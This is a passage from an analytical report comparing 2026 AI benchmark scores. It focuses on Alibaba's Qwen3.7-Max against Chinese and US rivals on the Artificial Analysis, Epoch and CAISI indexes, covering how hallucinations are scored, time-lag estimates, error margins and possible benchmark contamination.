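| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 30.1 | 33 | about 43 | – | −0.18 |
| SciCode | 48.8 | 53 | 50.0 | 47.0 | −0.35 |
| CritPt | 13.4 | 4–12 | 4–12 | – | – |

The last column adds up to about 2.6 points, and Qwen3.7-Max led Kimi by 2.7 overall. That leaves roughly 0.1 for CritPt, so Kimi was probably close to the top of the 4–12% range.

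Two results produced most of Qwen3.7-Max's lead over Kimi. Qwen3.7-Max succeeded in about nine more attempts on Terminal-Bench Hard, which added 1.1 points to the lead. It also had a lower hallucination rate, 23% compared with Kimi's 39%, which added another point.

Kimi was better than Qwen3.7-Max at scientific programming and slightly better at long documents and customer service. It also answered more of the factual questions correctly. Kimi accepts images, so it could look at the slides it made for GDPval-AA, which Qwen3.7-Max couldn't do, but it still had the lowest rating of the five models with known ratings on that test.

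Artificial Analysis gave that rating as 1520 on the day of Kimi's release and 1484 four days later. The lower figure corresponds to 49.2 points, which fits the 49% that Doubleword lists. If the index had used 1520, the test would have added only about 0.2 to Qwen3.7-Max's lead instead of 0.5.

The Chinese models had similar ratings on office work. In late April, DeepSeek V4 Pro had a rating of 1554, GLM-5.1 1535 and MiniMax-M2.7 1514. Qwen3.7-Max had 1546 in early June. DeepSeek's eight-point lead over Qwen3.7-Max means the grader should prefer DeepSeek's work about 51% of the time, and the ratings may have shifted in the weeks between the two dates.

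MiniMax-M2.7 was seven points behind Qwen3.7-Max overall. Terminal-Bench Hard accounted for 1.9 of those points, Humanity's Last Exam for 1.25 and τ²-Bench Telecom for 0.8. The two models scored almost the same on SciCode and AA-LCR, though Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max is much more expensive.

MiMo V2.5 Pro's scores on the three hardest tests can be inferred by elimination. Kimi and DeepSeek both scored about 36% on Humanity's Last Exam, so MiMo must have had the 34%. By the same reasoning, it scored 43% on Terminal-Bench Hard and probably about 4% on CritPt. It trailed Kimi on all three but tied with it overall, so it must have outscored Kimi on easier tests.

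The rivals' scores also help show how much each test counted. If GDPval-AA makes up two-thirds of the agent category and τ²-Bench Telecom one-third, DeepSeek V4 Pro's results add up to 50.7 before CritPt. A CritPt score of just over 12%, which is within the range Artificial Analysis gave, brings the total to the published 51.5. If the two agent tests had equal weights, the total would be too high even without CritPt, at 52.5. The proportions from version 4.1 also give too high a total, but by a smaller margin.

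### DeepSeek and the cost of guessing

Qwen3.7-Max led DeepSeek V4 Pro by 5.1 points, about 3.6 of which came from AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis measured a 94% hallucination rate for DeepSeek's model, which means it almost always gave an answer, even when it didn't have the right one.

On the Omniscience Index (correct answers minus wrong ones), it scored −10. MiMo V2.5 Pro scored +4, Kimi K2.6 +6 and Qwen3.7-Max +14. DeepSeek's accuracy can be worked out from its two figures. If *a* is the share of questions it answered correctly, then

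*a* − 0.94 × (1 − *a*) = −0.10

and *a* is about 0.43. So DeepSeek V4 Pro got about 43% of the questions right, against 30% for Qwen3.7-Max and 33% for Kimi. It also got about 53% of them wrong, more than three times as many as Qwen3.7-Max.

DeepSeek V4 Pro earned about 3.1 of the 12.5 index points available on AA-Omniscience, compared with 6.7 for Qwen3.7-Max and about 5.9 for Kimi K2.6. A model that declines every question gets 6.25 points. If DeepSeek V4 Pro had done that, it would have scored 54.7 on the index, ahead of Kimi K2.6.

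The order of the Chinese models therefore depends heavily on how guessing is scored. On the other nine tests together, Qwen3.7-Max earned 49.9 points, DeepSeek V4 Pro 48.4 and Kimi K2.6 48.0. Qwen was still first, but by less than two points, and DeepSeek was slightly ahead of Kimi.

DeepSeek did especially well on the agent tests. *Kimi K2.6 Challenges Open-Weights Champs*, an article in The Batch, reported that DeepSeek narrowly beat Kimi on five tests. The table shows four of them: GDPval-AA, τ²-Bench Telecom, Terminal-Bench Hard and IFBench. The fifth must be CritPt, because Kimi was ahead on all the others.

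A company that can check a model's answers, for instance by running the code it writes, may care much more about the nine tests other than AA-Omniscience, where the three models' scores were close.

### Who led from January to May

Alibaba was the third lab to lead the Chinese models on version 4.0, and the lead had changed hands often.

| Model | Lab | Score | In first place from | Days in first place |
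|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | 42 | start of version 4.0, January | until 27 January |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 47 | 27 January | 15 |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | 50 | 11 February | 55 |
| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | 51 | 7 April | 13 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 54 | 20 April | 29 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Alibaba | 56.6 | 19 May | |

Each date is either the model's release date or the date of Artificial Analysis's first article about it. GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek V3.2 both scored 42. Kimi K2.6 was tied for first place with MiMo V2.5 Pro from 22 April.

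Before Alibaba's release, no model had led for as long as two months. Z.ai held first place for 68 days in a row with GLM-5 and GLM-5.1, but others had almost caught up by the middle of that period. MiniMax-M2.7 reached 49.6 in March and MiMo-V2-Pro reached 49, compared with 50 for GLM-5.

The top Chinese score rose by almost 15 points in less than five months. Kimi K2.5 led the Chinese models in January with 47. By the end of April, DeepSeek's V4 Flash had the same score with 284 billion parameters, less than a third as many as Kimi K2.5.

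At the start of the year, Alibaba looked unlikely to lead the Chinese labs. Its flagship, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, was seven points behind Kimi K2.5 on the Intelligence Index. It scored 1170 on GDPval-AA, below GLM-4.7, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, and −34 on the Omniscience Index, well below DeepSeek V3.2 (−23) and Kimi K2.5 (−11). But it was already ahead of the others at following instructions, with 71% on IFBench.

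Several of the new leaders declined questions more often than their predecessors. GLM-5's hallucination rate was 56 percentage points lower than GLM-4.7's, mostly because it abstained more often, according to Artificial Analysis. Hallucination rate has a 6.25% weight in the index, so that drop accounts for 3.5 points of GLM-5's 8-point gain, before any change in accuracy. Kimi K2.6 reduced its predecessor's rate from 65% to 39%, which accounts for about 1.6 points of its 7-point gain. Qwen3.7-Max then did the same, with a smaller effect.

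Abstaining explains only part of the progress. Moonshot's rating on GDPval-AA rose from about 1300 with Kimi K2.5 to 1484 with Kimi K2.6, and Alibaba's rose by more than 370 points between January and May. Artificial Analysis said that Kimi K2.5's rating at release implied it would beat GLM-4.7 in 66% of comparisons. By the same formula, Qwen3.7-Max would beat Qwen3-Max-Thinking about 90% of the time, but this estimate is rough because the ratings are from different months.

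### Alibaba's comparisons and independent ones

Alibaba's own tests ranked its rivals in a different order. In the kernel demonstration, GLM-5.1 came second, Kimi K2.6 third and DeepSeek V4 Pro last.

The Vals Index, an average of tests run by the American company Vals AI, ranked those three models in the opposite order. The comparison page *Chinese Frontier Model Benchmarks (Jun 2026)* gives Qwen3.7-Max 57.3%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 56.2%, Kimi K2.6 55.6% and GLM-5.1 52.1%. The top three on the Intelligence Index without AA-Omniscience are in the same order. Alibaba was first on both indexes, but it led the next Chinese model by only about one point on the Vals Index.

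Xiaomi's model tied with Kimi on the Intelligence Index but scored much lower than Kimi in Vals AI's tests. Vals AI's *MiMo V2.5 Pro* ranks it 40th of 45 with 33.8%, compared with Kimi's 55.6%. The gap could be misleading, because the page includes models that came out later and the tests may have changed since Vals AI scored the others.

The evidence on coding is mixed. Alibaba reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.2 percentage points higher than Qwen3.7-Max on the bug-fixing test SWE-bench Verified. Alibaba has little reason to invent a result that favors a competitor, and the result is consistent with Artificial Analysis's tests, where DeepSeek was slightly ahead on SciCode and Qwen3.7-Max was ahead on Terminal-Bench Hard.

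Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max was the top Chinese model on Code Arena, where people compare websites built by the models. Build Fast with AI (2026), a weaker source, reports that it was fourth overall, with Z.ai's GLM-5.1 sixth and Kimi K2.6 eighth. GLM-5.1 had also been narrowly ahead of Kimi in April, so it seems to be better at web development than its place on the Intelligence Index suggests.

Alibaba also ranked first in China on Arena's text leaderboard, though much lower worldwide. A preview version of Qwen3.7-Max was 13th on 18 May and the only Chinese model in the top 15, according to SuanNi's *Qwen 3.7 Debuts*.

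The labs' own published scores are harder to compare because each lab chose its own test conditions. Alibaba Cloud averaged five runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and allowed five hours per task, while Artificial Analysis allowed two hours for Terminal-Bench Hard, a different edition of the command-line test. For SWE-bench, Alibaba used an internal program to let the model run commands and edit files. Moonshot used its own in-house program, according to its *Kimi K2.6* model card on Hugging Face, so a difference between the two labs' scores could come from the programs as well as the models.

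Alibaba most heavily advertised Qwen3.7-Max's ability to work alone for many hours, but this is the ability with the least independent evidence. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* noted that Artificial Analysis had not yet tested the model on its benchmark of long-running agent tasks. Moonshot had made a similar claim for Kimi K2.6 in April. In its demonstration, Kimi K2.6 spent more than 12 hours rewriting the software that runs a small Qwen model on a Mac, and raised the speed from about 15 to 193 tokens per second. Each lab picked the task for its own model, so the two demonstrations can't show which model would do better on the same task.

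## How far behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google was it?

When Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max came out on 19 May 2026, it was 3.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on version 4.0 of the index, 0.7 behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.6 behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Artificial Analysis gives an error margin of one point in *Opus 4.7* (2026), so Qwen3.7-Max was roughly level with the Anthropic and Google models but behind OpenAI's.

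The gap to OpenAI depended on GPT-5.5's reasoning effort setting. The model scored 60.2 at xhigh, the highest setting. At medium, it scored 57, about the same as Qwen3.7-Max, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026).

Claude Opus 4.8 took first place with 61.4 on 28 May, nine days after Alibaba released Qwen3.7-Max (Artificial Analysis, 2026). That left Qwen3.7-Max 4.8 points behind the leader.

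### A gap that kept reopening

In spring 2025, the best open-weight model, DeepSeek V3 0324, scored 22 points and the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 35, according to Artificial Analysis. By the end of April 2026, that 13-point gap had shrunk to six, between Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5.

This compares open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with US ones, and Qwen3.7-Max has closed weights. But the leading open model was Chinese and the leading closed model was American in both years, so it's a fair guide to which way the gap between the countries moved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned before answering and DeepSeek V3 0324 didn't, which accounts for some of the 13 points.

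During 2026 the gap between the best Chinese and the best US model went up and down:

| Date | Best Chinese model | Best US model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| early January | GLM-4.7, 42 | GPT-5.2, 51 | 9 |
| 27 January | **Kimi K2.5, 47** | GPT-5.2, 51 | 4 |
| 5 February | Kimi K2.5, 47 | **Claude Opus 4.6, 53** | 6 |
| 11 February | **GLM-5, 50** | Claude Opus 4.6, 53 | 3 |
| 19 February | GLM-5, 50 | **Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 57.2** | 7 |
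| 7 April | **GLM-5.1, 51** | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 57.2 | 6 |
| 20 April | **Kimi K2.6, 53.9** | Claude Opus 4.7, 57.3 | 3.4 |
| 23 April | Kimi K2.6, 53.9 | **GPT-5.5, 60.2** | 6.3 |
| 19 May | **Qwen3.7-Max, 56.6** | GPT-5.5, 60.2 | 3.6 |
| 28 May | Qwen3.7-Max, 56.6 | **Claude Opus 4.8, 61.4** | 4.8 |

Bold type marks the new release on each date. Four times a Chinese lab cut the gap to between three and four points, and each time an American lab widened it again within nine days. The Chinese labs therefore looked closer to the American labs in the ranking on 20 May than in March or June.

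Alibaba had never been closer to the frontier, as Artificial Analysis remarked, but the table shows that Z.ai had come slightly closer in February and Moonshot in April. The February figure is less certain. MEO Advisors, which republishes Artificial Analysis's scores, gives 53.6 for GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model released on the same day as Opus 4.6. If that model counts, Z.ai was nearly four points behind.

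### Where the points came from

The 3.6-point gap between Qwen3.7-Max and GPT-5.5 is the net result of much larger differences in both directions. The last two columns of this table show each US model's lead over Qwen3.7-Max in index points, calculated with the weights worked out above. A minus sign means Qwen3.7-Max was ahead.

| Test | Qwen3.7-Max | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5's lead | Opus 4.7's lead |
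|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | 52.3 | 64.3 | 62.6 | +1.99 | +1.72 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 30.1 | 57 | about 46 | +1.68 | +0.98 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 50.8 | 60.6 | 51.5 | +1.63 | +0.12 |
| CritPt | 13.4 | 27 | 12.0 | +0.85 | −0.09 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 38.1 | 44 | 39.6 | +0.74 | +0.19 |
| SciCode | 48.8 | 55.9* | 54.5 | +0.59 | +0.48 |
| AA-LCR | 69.0 | 73.3* | 70.3 | +0.27 | +0.08 |
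| GPQA Diamond | 92.3 | 93.2* | 91.4 | +0.06 | −0.06 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | 94.7 | 93.0* | 88.6 | −0.14 | −0.51 |
| IFBench | 80.5 | 71.6* | 58.6 | −0.56 | −1.37 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 77.1 | 14 | 64 | −3.94 | −0.82 |

The scores marked with an asterisk come from the catalogue page *GPT-5.5 (high)* and are for the effort setting below xhigh. The lower setting probably explains why GPT-5.5's leads add up to 3.2 points instead of 3.6. The Terminal-Bench Hard scores are from MEO Advisors' *Terminal-Bench Hard* (2026).

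Most of the Opus 4.7 results are on Artificial Analysis' page *Claude Opus 4.7*, and the rest are on another catalogue page, *Claude Opus 4.7 (Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort)*. For Humanity's Last Exam, the table uses the 39.6% that Artificial Analysis listed while version 4.0 of the index was current, not the 42.3% it lists now. With the older figure, the reconstructed weights give the model's published score of 57.3, which is good evidence that the weights are right.

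GPT-5.5 scored 3.6 points higher than Qwen3.7-Max overall. Its leads on Terminal-Bench Hard, CritPt and Humanity's Last Exam added up to 3.2 points, and its lead on office work added another two. Qwen3.7-Max offset these leads mainly on AA-Omniscience, where it was more than two points ahead.

Qwen3.7-Max scored higher than GPT-5.5 on this test by declining to answer more often. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, the highest share Artificial Analysis had recorded, while Qwen3.7-Max answered only 30% correctly. But GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 23% for Qwen3.7-Max. As a result, the test added 4.4 points to GPT-5.5's index score and 6.7 to Qwen3.7-Max's. GPT-5.5 led by about 5.9 points on the other nine tests combined.

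Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shows the effect of the scoring even more clearly. It scored 33 on the separate Omniscience Index, against Qwen3.7-Max's 14. That score and its hallucination rate of 50% imply an accuracy of about 55%. Its accuracy and hallucination rate together earned it 6.6 points on the Intelligence Index, slightly less than Qwen3.7-Max got, even though Qwen3.7-Max answered far fewer questions correctly.

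### Small gaps in the average, large gaps on hard tests

CritPt, the physics test, has a low weight in the index. GPT-5.5 produced roughly 95 correct solutions in 350 attempts, twice as many as Qwen3.7-Max's 47, but gained only 0.85 index points from it. For a physicist choosing between the two models, the difference in correct solutions would matter more than the difference in index points.

The easy tests dilute the differences further, because both models scored above 92% on GPQA Diamond and τ²-Bench Telecom. The gap is clear on the harder coding tests. Artificial Analysis's Coding Index combines Terminal-Bench Hard and SciCode. Qwen3.7-Max scored 50.1 on it, according to Design for Online's *Qwen*, compared with 52.5 for Opus 4.7 and 58.5 for GPT-5.5 at high effort.

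Converting GDPval-AA ratings to a 100-point scale makes a big difference look modest. GPT-5.5 had an Elo rating of 1785 at its launch, 239 above Qwen3.7-Max's rating in early June. The grader should therefore prefer GPT-5.5's reports and spreadsheets in about 80% of direct comparisons. This estimate is approximate because the ratings are from different dates, and GPT-5.5's had fallen to 1769 by late May.

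The near-ties with Anthropic and Google also hide differences, but here some favor Qwen3.7-Max and others favor its rivals. Opus 4.7 was far better at office work, with a rating of 1753, and far worse at following precise instructions, scoring 58.6% on IFBench against Qwen3.7-Max's 80.5%. On the three hardest tests, Qwen3.7-Max was within two percentage points of Opus 4.7. The case that Alibaba matched Anthropic is stronger for science and command-line work than for the office tasks that many businesses want done.

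Qwen3.7-Max was probably ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on GDPval-AA. In April, Gemini was about 470 Elo points behind GPT-5.5 on that benchmark, which puts it around 1315, so Qwen3.7-Max should win nearly 80% of comparisons between the two. But Gemini scored 45% on Humanity's Last Exam, seven percentage points more than Qwen3.7-Max, and 53.8% on Terminal-Bench Hard, three points more.

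Opus 4.8 then fixed several of the weaknesses that had kept Opus 4.7's score close to Qwen3.7-Max's. It gained 6.8 percentage points on Terminal-Bench Hard and 5.9 on τ²-Bench Telecom, where it caught up with Qwen3.7-Max. It also narrowly took the lead on Humanity's Last Exam. Its rating of 1890 on GDPval-AA implies that the grader would prefer its work to Qwen3.7-Max's in 88% of comparisons. It was still well behind on IFBench, at about 62%, and it trailed OpenAI's models on CritPt.

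### About three months by the index

A gap in points is a poor indicator of how long it might take to close. A common alternative is to count the time since a US model first reached the same score.

For Qwen3.7-Max, that model is Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Google released it on 19 February, and Artificial Analysis (2026) announced the same day that it led six of the ten tests. A chart in The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* shows it at 57 points, with Opus 4.6 second at 53. No earlier model had scored above 56.6. The gap between 19 February and 19 May is 89 days, about three months.

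The method is sensitive to small changes in the score. If Qwen3.7-Max had scored 57.4, which is within the error margin, only GPT-5.5 would have been ahead of it, and the lag would have been 26 days.

Measuring the gap in months also gives odd results when the leading score jumps, as it did in February. Kimi K2.6 scored 53.9 on 20 April, and the first US model above that was again Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so Moonshot was two months behind. A month later Alibaba released a better model but was three months behind, because Google had jumped from below 53.9 to above 56.6 in one release and both gaps are counted from that release.

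A trend line smooths out such jumps. The top US score rose about two points a month, from 51 with GPT-5.2, released on 11 December 2025, to 60.2 with GPT-5.5 on 23 April. A straight line between the two reaches Qwen3.7-Max's score of 56.6 on 2 March, a lag of about two and a half months. The two calculations roughly agree, but both depend on the index's choice of tests and weights.

The lag was longer on some individual tests. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 53.0% on Terminal-Bench Hard and Opus 4.6 was rated 1619 on GDPval-AA, both better than Qwen3.7-Max's results. Both models came out on 5 February, three and a half months before Qwen3.7-Max. Qwen3.7-Max matched Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's total score but was well behind it on AA-Omniscience accuracy and Humanity's Last Exam.

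### Models the public couldn't use

All of these figures measure the time between public releases. A lab may finish a model months before releasing it, or never release it, and the index can't show how far ahead such a model is.

In May, at least one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, was available only to selected organisations. In April it ranked first among ten models on Anthropic's own capabilities index, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). When Anthropic announced Opus 4.8, it said that a small number of organisations were using a model through Project Glasswing, its restricted-access programme, and that it planned to release a new class of model above Opus.

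On 9 June, three weeks after Qwen3.7-Max, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. It led version 4.1 of the index with 60 points, four more than Opus 4.8, though Artificial Analysis (2026) noted in mid-June that the model was then unavailable. The real gap between Alibaba and the strongest US models in May was therefore larger than 3.6 points, by an amount that version 4.0 can't measure.

Chinese labs may also hold models back, so delays at US labs don't necessarily make the lag longer. If Alibaba and Google both waited six weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, the delays would cancel out. The three-month figure is too short only if US labs held their models back for longer than Chinese labs did, and Anthropic's restricted model is a reason to think at least one did.

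### Six months according to Epoch AI

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale has no maximum, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. Qwen3.7-Max scores 153.2, the highest of any Chinese model released by the end of May. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scores 155.1, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scores 156.3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 158.6.

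Epoch ranks the top models in much the same order as the Intelligence Index, but the time lag is twice as long. Google's Gemini 3 Pro already scored 153.4 at its release on 18 November 2025, six months before Qwen3.7-Max. Epoch also lists GPT-5.5 Pro, a stronger variant of OpenAI's model, at 161.3, so Qwen3.7-Max was further behind the best publicly available US model than it was behind GPT-5.5.

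Epoch's estimates are uncertain, so they are better evidence that a gap exists than of its exact length. The interval for Qwen3.7-Max runs from 150.8 to 160.4, which includes Epoch's central estimate for GPT-5.5. At the bottom of that interval, the lag would be six months, because no US model in Epoch's data passed 150.8 before Gemini 3 Pro. At the top, only GPT-5.5 Pro would be ahead, and it was less than a month old.

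The American company xAI trailed Qwen3.7-Max. Epoch puts Grok 4.3 Beta at 148.9, more than four points lower, and Grok 4.3 was also behind on the Intelligence Index, with 53.2 according to MEO Advisors. So "the US lead" in these comparisons means the lead of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### Eight months according to the US government

The longest estimate comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. On 1 May, before Qwen3.7-Max was released, CAISI (2026) published an evaluation that put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, with performance close to GPT-5's. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated.

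CAISI used nine benchmarks in five areas: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of them had tasks that were not public: a set of visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, and CAISI's own PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line tool in a different programming language.

To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from the design of school exams, called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

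P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task solves it half the time. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the successes and failures, weighting the five areas equally. It then reports ability on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of success.

GPT-5.5 scored 1260 on this scale, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 12.5 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

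Nearly all of that distance came from three of the nine benchmarks:

| Average score | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and cybersecurity | 76% | 56% | 41% |
| The other six | 92% | 87% | 88% |

DeepSeek was level with Opus 4.6 on the six benchmarks in the bottom row, which cover mathematics, science and bug-fixing. On the other three, it was 15 percentage points behind Opus 4.6 and 35 behind GPT-5.5. The same pattern appears in the Intelligence Index, where GPT-5.5 has almost no lead on GPQA Diamond but scores twice as high on CritPt.

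### Why the estimates disagree

DeepSeek has estimated that it trails the leading models by three to six months. Its published test results imply a smaller gap, since they would place V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which CAISI described as about two months old.

Part of the disagreement disappears when the same model goes through each method. The first two rows here use the date when a US model first exceeded the Chinese model's score:

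| Estimate | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K2.6 | Qwen3.7-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index v4.0 | 2.5 months | 2 months | 3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 8.5 months | 5 months | 6 months |
| CAISI | about 8 months | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 3–6 months | – | – |

Epoch and CAISI estimate almost the same lag for DeepSeek, and both compare it with GPT-5. But Epoch estimates a much shorter lag for Kimi K2.6, which was released in the same week. CAISI's eight-month estimate is for one Chinese lab's model, and there is little reason to apply it to Alibaba's.

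Qwen3.7-Max was therefore three months behind on one index and six months behind on the other. Some of the difference comes from the choice of tests. The Intelligence Index has no cybersecurity test and no abstract puzzles, two of the areas where CAISI found DeepSeek furthest behind. A quarter of the index's weight goes to a category in which Qwen3.7-Max did very well, largely by following instructions closely and declining to answer questions.

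The results also depend on who picks the tests. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks for its own report, and a lab has an incentive to show the ones that suit its model. CAISI committed to its list before it saw the results. It also used unpublished tasks that DeepSeek could not have trained on, and the model did badly on them. This fits the suspicion that Chinese labs tune their models to well-known public tests, but it doesn't prove it, because the unpublished tasks were also among the hardest, and a weaker model would fall behind on hard tasks even without such tuning.

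CAISI's set-up may have added to the gap. On SWE-bench Verified, a bug-fixing test, CAISI measured 74% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 79% for Opus 4.6. Alibaba's launch announcement lists 80.6% and 80.8% for the same models, so DeepSeek's model scored almost seven percentage points lower in CAISI's test and Anthropic's less than two points lower. CAISI limited how many tokens a model could use per task, which could hurt a model that reasons at great length, as DeepSeek's does. A configuration error is unlikely, because CAISI checked its installation by reproducing DeepSeek's own result on GPQA Diamond.

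The scores are also calculated differently. In an average of percentages, a test that every leading model passes still counts toward the total and narrows the gaps between scores. CAISI's estimate depends mostly on tasks that some models solve and others fail, because a task that every model solves provides almost no information about which is better. Artificial Analysis has since moved toward CAISI's approach for comparisons over time. Its *AI Trends* page now tracks the US and China with a separate Progress Index, which uses item response theory, and the company keeps the Intelligence Index for ranking current models.

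## How reliable was the order of the models?

*Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* ranked Alibaba's model fifth or seventh on the same score, depending on whether the ranking counted each model once or counted each effort setting separately.

### Fourth, fifth or seventh

Qwen3.7-Max ranked fifth when Alibaba released it, behind GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4. MEO Advisors reported a score of 56.8 for GPT-5.4.

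The ranking listed GPT-5.5 separately at each effort setting. It scored 60 points at xhigh, 59 at high and 57 at medium, according to lmlearning.cn. If every entry counts, Qwen3.7-Max was seventh, because the high and medium entries also ranked above it. If only each lab's best model counts, Alibaba was fourth, behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Two later copies of the ranking give other results. MEO Advisors, which lists one row per model, has Qwen3.7-Max sixth on 7 June because Claude Opus 4.8 had come out on 28 May. The lmlearning.cn copy from 31 May has it seventh, but only by coincidence, because it includes Opus 4.8 and leaves out the full-size GPT-5.4, and these two differences cancel out.

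Counting each setting as its own row is useful to a developer, who has to choose a setting as well as a model. The setting can matter more than the brand. GPT-5.5 dropped from 60 points at xhigh to 51 at low, and Opus 4.7 dropped from 57 at max to 52 at high, which is below Kimi K2.6. Counting rows makes little sense for comparing labs or countries, because a lab can fill several places with one model. OpenAI's two extra rows moved Alibaba down two places without adding a competitor.

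"First among Chinese models" doesn't depend on the method of counting. In May, no other Chinese model had a row above 54 points.

### What the margin of error settles

A reasoning model picks each token partly at random, so its score changes a little each time the tests are run. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. Artificial Analysis sets it to 0.6 for reasoning models, unless the lab recommends another value. For non-reasoning models it uses 0, which removes nearly all of the randomness.

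Artificial Analysis ran certain models more than ten times and estimated from those runs that the index has a 95% confidence interval of less than ±1%, VentureBeat reported. A single score should therefore usually be within 1% of the average the model would get over many runs.

Because of the percent sign, the interval could be either one index point, the error margin Artificial Analysis gave for Opus 4.7, or 1% of the score, which is 0.57 points for Qwen3.7-Max. The calculations here use the full point because it is more cautious.

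A gap between two models is less certain than either score, because both scores can be off. If each has an error of ±1 point and the errors are independent, the error for the gap is

√(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4 points.

The last column of this table gives the estimated probability that the two models would swap places if Artificial Analysis averaged many runs of the same tests.

| Model | Score | Gap to Qwen3.7-Max | Chance of the opposite order |
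|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 60.2 | +3.6 | almost none |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | 59 | about +2.4 | under 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 57.3 | +0.7 | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57.2 | +0.6 | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | 57 | about +0.4 | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.8 | +0.2 | 39% |
| **Qwen3.7-Max** | **56.6** | | |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (high) | 55.3 | −1.3 | 4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 53.9 | −2.7 | almost none |
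| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 53.8 | −2.8 | almost none |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (max) | 51.5 | −5.1 | almost none |

The scores don't establish the order of Qwen3.7-Max, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Opus 4.7. Among individual models, Qwen3.7-Max could have ranked anywhere from second to fifth, with a small chance of sixth. The published scores put it fifth, but it would be better described as one of a group of four behind GPT-5.5.

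Qwen3.7-Max trails GPT-5.5 at its top setting, and leads every other Chinese model, by much more than the margin of error. With the narrower interval of 0.57 points, the margin for a gap between two models shrinks to 0.8 points. Qwen3.7-Max's lead over Gemini 3.5 Flash is then also clear, but the four models in the group are still too close to separate.

### What the interval leaves out

The interval covers only the variation between runs of the same tests, so a mistake that recurs in every run doesn't widen it. For instance, repeating AA-LCR with its faulty official answers would not have exposed them.

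The choice of questions is a larger source of error. Terminal-Bench Hard has 44 tasks and about a sixth of the index's weight, so each task is worth almost 0.4 index points. Two tasks that Opus 4.7 could solve and Qwen3.7-Max could not would produce the whole gap between them. Artificial Analysis had dropped a few tasks from this set because the outside software they depended on caused problems.

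The questions in each test can be treated as a random sample from a larger pool of similar ones. By a rough calculation, a new sample could move Qwen3.7-Max's score by two to three points in either direction, mostly because of Terminal-Bench Hard. The gaps between models should move less, since a harder set of questions would lower every model's score. How much less depends on whether the models fail on the same tasks, which the published averages don't show.

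Qwen3.7-Max, which led Kimi K2.6 by 2.7 points, would almost certainly still be ahead in another run of the same tests. That is less certain for a new set of tasks, because its nine or so extra successes on Terminal-Bench Hard could come from as few as three tasks, with three attempts at each.

The choice of questions can also favour some labs. Humanity's Last Exam filtered its questions by testing them on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The exam may be biased against those six, so Artificial Analysis discourages comparing them with other models on it. None of the six was a contender in May 2026, but if their successors share some of the same weaknesses, the exam could be slightly harder for American models than for Chinese ones. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview still scored higher on it than Qwen3.7-Max.

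### Could the labs have trained on the questions?

Anyone can download the questions for most of the ten tests. Labs train their models on text from the web, which may include test questions and their answers. A lab can also tune a model on tasks that closely resemble a well-known test. Either way, the model's score can rise by more than its general ability.

When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.2 of the index in September, it doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers from its version 4.1 level to 40%, and said it did so to prevent gaming. Version 4.3 raised the share to 45% by adding a set of office automation tasks that the software company Zapier keeps unpublished. Neither announcement accused a particular lab of gaming the tests.

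In version 4.0, only AA-Omniscience and CritPt were private. By the weights worked out above, they made up about 19% of the index. But 600 of AA-Omniscience's 6,000 questions were public, and Artificial Analysis removed them in a later edition.

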